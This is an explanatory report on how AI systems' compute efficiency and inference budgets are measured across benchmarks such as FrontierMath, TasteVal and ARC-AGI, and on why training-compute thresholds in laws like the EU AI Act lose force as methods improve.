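Reference system time still favours methods that happen to suit the reference machine. The time per step on one machine also can't show how well a method would run across thousands of chips.

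## Comparing systems by what they spend while working

Inference compute, which a model uses after training, hardly affects the score on a short question with one quick answer. But in many current tests, an agent has to repair software, break into a simulated network or solve a research-level maths problem, and it can keep searching and retrying for as long as the tester allows. A low score may then mean only that the agent ran out of budget. A fair comparison of two agents therefore has to include each one's budget, and the result depends partly on the unit used to measure it.

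### Tokens, dollars and FLOP

Testers most often limit tokens, but the computation per token varies between models. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 19 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V2, which has far fewer active parameters. Token totals also depend on which tokens the tester counts. An agent typically rereads the record of its work at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the record is only 125,000 tokens long after 250 turns, but the agent has read nearly 16 million. Providers can store the results of earlier reading (caching), so most of those 16 million tokens need little new computation.

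A cost in dollars combines all these tokens at the prices customers pay, but the seller sets those prices. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the same as Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Equal prices don't show that the models need equal compute. A bill can also shrink while the model and its results stay the same. In early experiments for a test of research ability, better use of caching cut one agent's costs about fivefold without affecting its performance (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026, *TasteVal*).

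FLOP come closest to measuring physical compute, but outsiders can't count them when a developer keeps the number of parameters secret. FLOP counts also don't explain why Astra's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, since a model does roughly the same number of operations for each. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle.

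### How scores rise with the budget

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much difference the budget makes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults, and helped the models use them in two ways:

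- When an agent's record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and carried on.
- On the five main benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half they learned only that it had been saved.

The table shows average scores on three of the benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields, FrontierMath has very hard maths problems, and SWE-Bench Pro has software engineering tasks. The scores at the usual budget are the final scores minus the reported gains.

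| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Score | Largest budget (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 29.8% | 5 million | 41.7% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 50.8% | 10 million | 62.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 67.0% | 30 million | 67.3% |

Using ten times as many tokens raised scores on FrontierMath by 11.7 points, about as much as ten times the training compute raised scores on GPQA Diamond in Denain's data. The tests differ, but the comparison suggests that letting a model work longer can be a cheap substitute for training a larger one. However, the user has to pay for the extra work on every task.

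The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems, and the gains varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose so little partly because some testers already allow 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to 16 million tokens. Every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

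Feedback explains much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting more answers raised scores by 25.2 points when models were told whether their answers were right, and by 9.3 points without this feedback. A programmer can often check an answer by running tests, but someone asking an expert-level question usually can't. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks. The curves therefore show what a model can find with a large budget, which may be more than a user would get from it.

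Dividing the same token budget differently also changes the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget added less than three points on average, and three of the newest models did worse because each attempt was too short. Published results rarely give enough detail to tell such cases apart. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no cost limit.

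### Why fixed budgets understate newer models

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, while most of the later ones kept improving. A test that stops at 1 million tokens therefore captures most of what the older models can do but understates what the newer ones can do. The newer models still score higher, but by less than they would with more tokens.

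To find out where the newer models' gains came from, McFadyen and colleagues separated three things:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach.
- Reliability is how often it solves those tasks.

A small token budget hides newer models' progress on tasks that take a long time to solve. It would have been enough to show their progress if they had only solved the same tasks with fewer tokens. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty, with the token figures converted from logarithms.

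| Test | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |

Reach improved on all six tests and reliability on five, so McFadyen and colleagues conclude that these mattered more than efficiency. But on the hacking challenges, the newest model needed only about a quarter as many tokens as one released a year earlier.

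Fixed budgets understate newer models on only some tests. Extra tokens helped newer models clearly more than older ones on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such difference on the other three. On the hacking challenges and TerminalBench, every model was still improving when it reached the limit, so even these budgets were too small to show how much the models could do.

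### Measuring research skill in chip-hours

Tokens are often a minor cost when an agent does AI research, because its experiments need chips too. *TasteVal* therefore limits experiments instead of tokens. It measures what Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Its eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each run works as follows:

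1. The model under test describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the program, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results.
3. The model reads the report and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.
5. The model's chosen submission gets a score on test data that the model has not seen.

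Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent with the same limits. Using the same agent prevents differences in programming skill from affecting the result. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. They count the weaker run's full 40 hours and only the hours the stronger run took to reach that score. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model ends on a score that the expert reached after 4 hours, its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1. This rule always gives a comparison, even when one side could never match the other's best result. But a model gets no credit for how far it surpasses the expert by the end. To reduce this problem,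 Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results to the expert scale.

The evaluation covered 20 models, with six runs per task. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately poor solution and 1 is the expert's final score.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
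| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 is clearly more efficient than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, since it sets the models' average run against the best human attempt.

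### Doubling every 3 months or every 15

Frontier models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7–5.0) since then. Their final score doubled every 14.6 months (8.4–29.8) throughout, with no significant change of pace.

These results are compatible because scores usually improve more slowly late in a run. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.7 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. Models that finish at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 then have multipliers of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. Doubling the multiplier from 0.25 to 0.5 takes a score gain of 0.2, but doubling it again takes a gain of only 0.1. Steady progress in final scores can therefore appear as accelerating progress in efficiency as models approach the expert's level.

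The published results fit this explanation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score rose about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold.

The acceleration still matters to a laboratory short of time for experiments. If a model reaches the expert's result in half the time, the laboratory benefits as much as if its chips had become twice as fast. But the trend doesn't show that models' best results are improving faster. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submissions by originality, it found none with a component new to the literature.

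The steadier trend also doesn't prove that final scores have not accelerated. The most likely date for a change of pace was the same December day, but with so few tasks the evidence was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The two doubling times aren't directly comparable, because the final score, unlike hours, has no natural zero. Its zero depends on which poor solution the researchers chose, and a different choice would change the doubling time.

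The multiplier also leaves out the compute the model uses to think. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, a difference equal to about three and a half months of the recent trend. Forcing it to think even longer between experiments raised the multiplier by a further factor of 1.38 (0.86–2.18) and the total cost by 53%. Some of the trend could therefore come from newer models thinking longer.

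However, including that cost wouldn't help the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. About $100 of each was for the H100.

It is less certain that the skill would carry over to frontier research, where experiments are larger and success is harder to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested judgment without experiments by showing models two versions of an experiment design, one with a planted flaw, and asking which was sounder. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, against 25% for guessing. The researchers removed the easiest pairs and estimate that about 14% of the rest are invalid,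 so even a perfect judge might fall short of 100%. Still, the result suggests that models are less reliable when they can't try an idea and see the score.

Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on which trend they use. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency estimate into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone sets off ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it uses the faster of the two trends.

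### The falling price of a fixed score

For most users, the cost that matters is the price of getting a task done. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of a fixed benchmark score falls. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time, with prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They then fitted the equation

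log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(y/(1 − y)) + β₂ × t

where y is the benchmark score, t is time and the βs are fitted constants. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main results cover only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
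|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 |
| Practice problems for AIME, a maths competition | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall. For software engineering, the interval around their estimate is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all.

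By one estimate, better algorithms cut the price of running AI models about threefold a year. The estimate uses the prices of open-weight models, which should depend less on profit margins than closed models' prices do. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The threefold figure excludes a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs.

The threefold estimate describes only the best deals on the market. Across all open-weight models, including those that didn't improve on earlier ones, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

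The fall in running costs also happens to match the rate at which Ho and colleagues found that training compute requirements fall. Under the Chinchilla rule, however, a model that needs a third of the training compute has only about 1.7 times (√3) fewer parameters, and its running cost per token would fall by the same factor. The rest of the fall in running costs must come from other sources, such as mixture-of-experts designs, smaller models trained for longer, or more efficient software.

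Some earlier estimates were much higher. An Epoch AI analysis of prices per token at a fixed level of performance found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Prices per token make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, because these models write far more tokens for each answer. But Gundlach and colleagues also found large differences between levels, with a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest.

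Despite these falls, benchmarking the latest models has not become cheaper. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test. New models are often larger and reason for longer, which offsets the lower price of reaching a given score.

### When people become the better value

If both people and agents can do a job, one can compare what each achieves for the same money. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon for optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a number such as training time. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the experts only on budgets smaller than this. The measure is based on the assumption that agents find easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas sooner than people do.

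METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record suggested that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then gave each agent up to $10,000 for model use and chip time.

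| Agent | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | $0 |

The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Even the two best agents cut the record by only about 1 to 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced roughly 50 to 60% of that improvement, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the exact target.

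The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people need $1,000 for each 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120. If they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Chip time made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks a better setup would need much less of it. But cheaper experiments probably wouldn't change the horizon much, because the agents had largely run out of useful ideas.

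An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. On four *TasteVal* tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against cost, Opus 5.5 outscored the experts for less money throughout, so it had no horizon within those budgets. The NanoGPT program was a harder starting point because contributors had been improving it for nearly two years.

### Cost per task in the ARC-AGI tests

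The organisers of the ARC-AGI tests report costs alongside scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and joins the points for the same model at different reasoning levels, which makes it easy to see where more reasoning stops helping. In 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* gave these figures for Claude Opus 4.8 on the two older, non-interactive versions of the test:

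| Reasoning level | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Maximum | 92.5% | $2.33 | not completed | not completed |

On ARC-AGI-2, moving from low to medium reasoning added 9.5 points and cost 42% more. Moving from medium to high added less than half a point and cost another 15%.

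The system with the lowest cost per solved task isn't always the most useful. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. That is $0.83 per solved task, compared with $2.70 for Opus 4.8 at its low setting. But the cheaper system failed most of the tasks, and running it again might not have solved them. Competition entries run under strict compute limits, so they also show what improved methods can achieve within those limits. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top entry a year later scored 91.25%.

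The leading commercial models now score almost the same. In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all have 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they range from 93.8% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, which scores models on how many actions they take, not how much money they spend, they range from 97.7% to 100%. A customer choosing among them for this kind of task would learn more by comparing their costs.

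Those costs depend on both the model and the software around it. In ARC Prize's standard setup, an agent carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An alternative setup preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the alternative, according to EconoTimes. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the standard run, according to R&D World. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may have to work things out again, which adds to the cost. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A plot of score against cost therefore compares combinations of model and software, and a model can look inefficient because of a setup that its developer didn't choose.

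## When the more efficient system is not the more capable one

A high compute multiplier shows that a system used its resources well, not that it can do more than its rivals or ever will. Some methods learn quickly and then stop improving, and some tiny systems are very good at one kind of puzzle and can do nothing else. The strongest model on the market may be an inefficient one whose developer spent more.

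### Rising quickly and stopping early

Scores in reinforcement learning level off, which makes it a good place to separate how fast a method improves from how far it gets. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) comparing versions of this training. In most experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised maths problems, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

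R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that are correct after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change in method can therefore raise the ceiling, make the curve rise faster, or both.

The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to results from the first half and got a ceiling of 100%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5%, and the model did level off at about 65%.

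Many of the choices that researchers had expected to raise peak performance, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed the speed. A few raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, but at a price:

| Training run | Ceiling (A) | Halfway point (C_mid, GPU-hours) |
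|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |

Both changes make the model take over four times as long to get halfway to its ceiling, so a developer who judged every method after a few thousand GPU-hours would have rejected both. If the model started with 30% of its answers right, the fitted curves imply that the run with longer answers starts to score higher than the other after about 35,000 GPU-hours. That figure is rough because repeated runs suggest an error of about 0.02 in each ceiling, and these two ceilings are only 0.035 apart.

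An invented example with a simpler formula shows what such a crossing does to a comparison. Let

score = ceiling × C / (C + midpoint)

and give the quick method a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow method a ceiling of 0.75 and a midpoint of 8,000.

| GPU-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 8,000 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 27,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
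| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The quick method reaches a score of 0.50 with 5,000 GPU-hours and the slow one needs 16,000, so the quick method is 3.2 times as efficient. At 0.59 it is half as efficient, needing 59,000 GPU-hours to the slow method's 29,500. The quick method never reaches 0.60, so the multiplier is undefined above that score. This is a worse limitation than the LSTM has relative to the Transformer, because on the fitted curves the LSTM can still catch up by using increasingly more compute.

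A developer may not be able to see the ceiling coming. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half well, both at 16,000 GPU-hours and at 100,000, but this only extended the curve to twice the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that scores usually level off late, beyond the reach of most training budgets. Before then, a straight line, which has no ceiling, also fits the scores very well when they are plotted against the logarithm of compute. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths and less so in coding and planning. In the invented example, someone who stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours could perhaps predict the scores at 10,000, where the quick method is still well ahead.

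The ceiling also depends on the combination of recipe, model and data. When Khatri and colleagues took their final recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceilings all stayed within about 0.02 of each other. Even the training objective, which had moved the ceiling a great deal in an earlier comparison, now mainly affected speed. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the value of one change in pretraining depended on the others. Model size mattered more. The larger Llama 4 Scout had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though that comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain either model.

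Khatri and colleagues advise developers to raise the performance ceiling first and work on speed afterwards. This is sound advice for a company with 100,000 GPU-hours, but a university group with 3,000 would get a better model from the quick method.

### Tiny puzzle solvers

The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles on coloured grids. In each puzzle, a few examples show how to transform one grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025) introduced HRM, a network with just 27 million parameters. The paper reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles, with no pretraining on text.

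*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then simplified the design and got better results. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It stores a draft answer and a set of intermediate values. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the intermediate values several times and then revises the draft. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model of the time, scored 4.9%. By Jolicoeur-Martineau's count, TRM has less than 0.01% of the parameters of such models. The same approach solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus.

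Those results are striking, but they show little about what else the networks can do. HRM can't attempt an ARC puzzle that was missing from its training, let alone answer a question in words. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains why. The network receives an input grid and an identification number for the puzzle, but not the examples that show the rule. During training, it has to learn which transformation goes with each number, so its developers must train it on the examples from every puzzle in the test, though not on the answers.

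When ARC Prize removed the other puzzles and trained HRM only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's skill was therefore specific to the puzzles in the test. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that TRM also relies on puzzle identification numbers. In addition, no single TRM network design suits every puzzle. The best Sudoku version has no attention, and adding attention cut the score from 87% to 75%.

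HRM's hierarchical design mattered little. An ordinary Transformer of the same size, with no tuning, came within about five points of it. Repeatedly refining the answer during training mattered far more, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Vakde later matched TRM with a small Transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*).

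A model with few parameters isn't necessarily cheap to run, either. HRM cost $1.48 per task in ARC Prize's test because each run included training. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 for less than half as much per task, although that price doesn't separately count the huge cost of training Opus. Vakde spent 67 cents on the whole test, which suggests that HRM's cost came more from its implementation than from the general approach.

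The cheapest example uses no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules that explain a puzzle's examples. It scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per task. Per solved puzzle, that is about 3,000 times cheaper than the winner of the 2025 competition, though the winner was tested on hidden puzzles. Case and Danger also adapted the approach to recover differential equations from noisy data, so the idea behind a narrow solver can apply to problems outside the solver's own domain.

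All these systems are far from the best scores. The table mixes public and hidden puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, as tested by ARC Prize | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's Transformer | not stated | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | no network | not stated | 13% |
| Model trained from scratch, 2026 competition | 76 million | not stated | 36% |
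| Winner of the 2026 competition | not stated | not stated | 91% |
| Leading commercial models, November 2026 | undisclosed | 98.5% | 94–96% |

The 76-million-parameter model in Faisal's report on the competition shows that small networks have improved a great deal since TRM. The commercial models still solve more than twice as many of these puzzles and can also write software and prove theorems.

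### Capability bought with scale

A developer with mediocre methods can have the best model if it uses enough compute. GPT-4.5 had the top score in Mertens and colleagues' sample despite a negative efficiency term, though that term depends on an uncertain compute estimate. Grok 4 is a similar case, since GPT-5 soon roughly matched it with far less training compute.

A hypothetical developer X trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and a compute multiplier of 1, while developer Y has only 10^26 FLOP but a multiplier of 4. X's effective compute is 10^27 and Y's is 4 × 10^26, so X has the stronger model even though Y's method is more efficient. By Mertens and colleagues' slope for MMLU-Pro, if Y's model scores 70%, X's scores 76%. If Y later raises enough money to match X's budget, its next model scores about 84%.

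X's spending may be sensible. Customers who want the best model available won't wait a year for Y to find the money, and X may be able to copy Y's methods in the meantime.

The same thing happens with spending at run time. In late 2025, the leading system on ARC-AGI-2 was Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45% at $77.16 per problem. A system from the AI lab Poetiq then scored 54% at $30.57, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq's system was stronger and cheaper than Deep Think, but it cost about 150 times as much per task as the 2025 competition winner, which scored 30 points lower. In 2026, Opus 4.8 beat Poetiq's score at about an eighteenth of the cost, so the expensive result was an early sign of what would soon be possible for much less money.

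### Choosing a measure for the question

How dangerous a model is now depends mainly on the capability it has reached, and hardly at all on how efficiently it was trained. A model that can break into a company's network is no safer because its developer used ten times more training compute than necessary. Testers should therefore measure what a model can achieve with a large inference budget and good software. Running costs matter somewhat, since an attack that costs $100,000 to attempt will happen less often than one that costs $100.

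Training efficiency matters a great deal for how soon others will have the same capability, which depends on the least compute needed to reach it and how fast that requirement falls. X's model might require 10^27 FLOP with X's methods, but only a quarter of that with Y's. If Y publishes its methods, many more organisations can afford to train a model that capable. Training efficiency stops mattering once somebody publishes or steals the finished model, because a newcomer then needs only enough hardware to run it. For example, Faisal reports that the winning systems from the 2026 ARC competition are all open source and run offline. ARC Prize gives the compute limit for competition entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

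Forecasting future capability also requires measuring efficiency at the scale the developer will reach. In the invented example, a multiplier measured at 5,000 GPU-hours would have favoured the quick method and given the wrong forecast for 100,000. Besides the current efficiency ratio, a forecaster needs to know how quickly each method improves with compute, where it levels off, and whether the developer can get the compute. An efficient method developed by a group with little money may not produce a frontier model until a richer group adopts it.

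### Does efficiency on a narrow test predict anything?

One could object that the efficiency people measure in practice, on a particular puzzle or game, predicts neither danger nor growth. TRM was very efficient but posed no danger. Conversely, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

OpenAI traced much of that poor result to the software around the model. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning. The low score was therefore poor evidence of how efficiently the model learns.

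Developers can also tune a system to the test. After Poetiq reported 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, one observer objected that the approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not work on real tasks, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Reinforcement learning has a less obvious version of this problem. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on problems like those in the training set kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled, so a curve fitted only to the first kind of problem would not have shown the stall.

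This objection is strong against any single test, and it is a good reason to measure efficiency on varied text or many benchmarks. But it is too strong as a claim about narrow tests in general. Muon, for example, became known through the NanoGPT speedrun before developers adopted it for much larger models. It is less clear whether the techniques behind the tiny puzzle solvers will also prove useful in larger models. Refining a draft answer over many rounds works very well on grids and Sudokus, where the network can train on the same kind of puzzle it will face, but this does not show that it would make a general model more efficient to train.

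## Compute and loss as stand-ins for capability in safety limits

A safety rule would ideally limit capability itself, but a rule about whether to train a model has to apply before the model exists and can be tested. Lawmakers have therefore set limits on training compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on pretraining loss. Compute and loss are easier to measure than capability, but they become less reliable indicators of it as methods improve.

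### Why laws count compute

Before a large training run, a developer has to reserve chips and choose the size of the model and the amount of data, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. The European Union's AI Act makes use of this by presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

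Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark scores or number of business users. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a similar rule, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In late November 2026,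 David Sacks warned that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP could raise costs, according to EconoTimes.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of safety rules based on training compute. Developers know early how much compute a model will use, outsiders can check the amount, and it tends to rise with capability. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Other evidence should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

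### What a fixed limit allows after a few years

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and better methods then cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a rate near the low end of published estimates.

| Years later | What 10^25 FLOP is worth in the original methods | Compute needed to match a model at the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
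| 1 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, so the three-year row describes December 2026. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can now stay just under the threshold and train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods. At tenfold a year, the rate favoured in Epoch AI's newsletter, the same compute would be equivalent to 10^28 FLOP. If efficiency gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, small runs gain less than the last column implies.

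A regulator could lower or raise the compute threshold, depending on which models the rule is meant to cover. To keep covering models as capable as those the rule first caught, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. That would include Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and was never near the frontier. Training compute has also grown, with Grok 4 using about 50 times the European threshold, so a regulator that wanted to cover only the leading models would have to raise it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but the Commission would first have to decide which of these aims the rule serves.

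In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. For example, much smaller models overtook Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, within about a year. One of them, Llama 3 8B, took an estimated fifth as much compute to train. Hooker also objected that training compute doesn't account for later improvements, such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step. She recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes and a risk score that combines compute with other measures.

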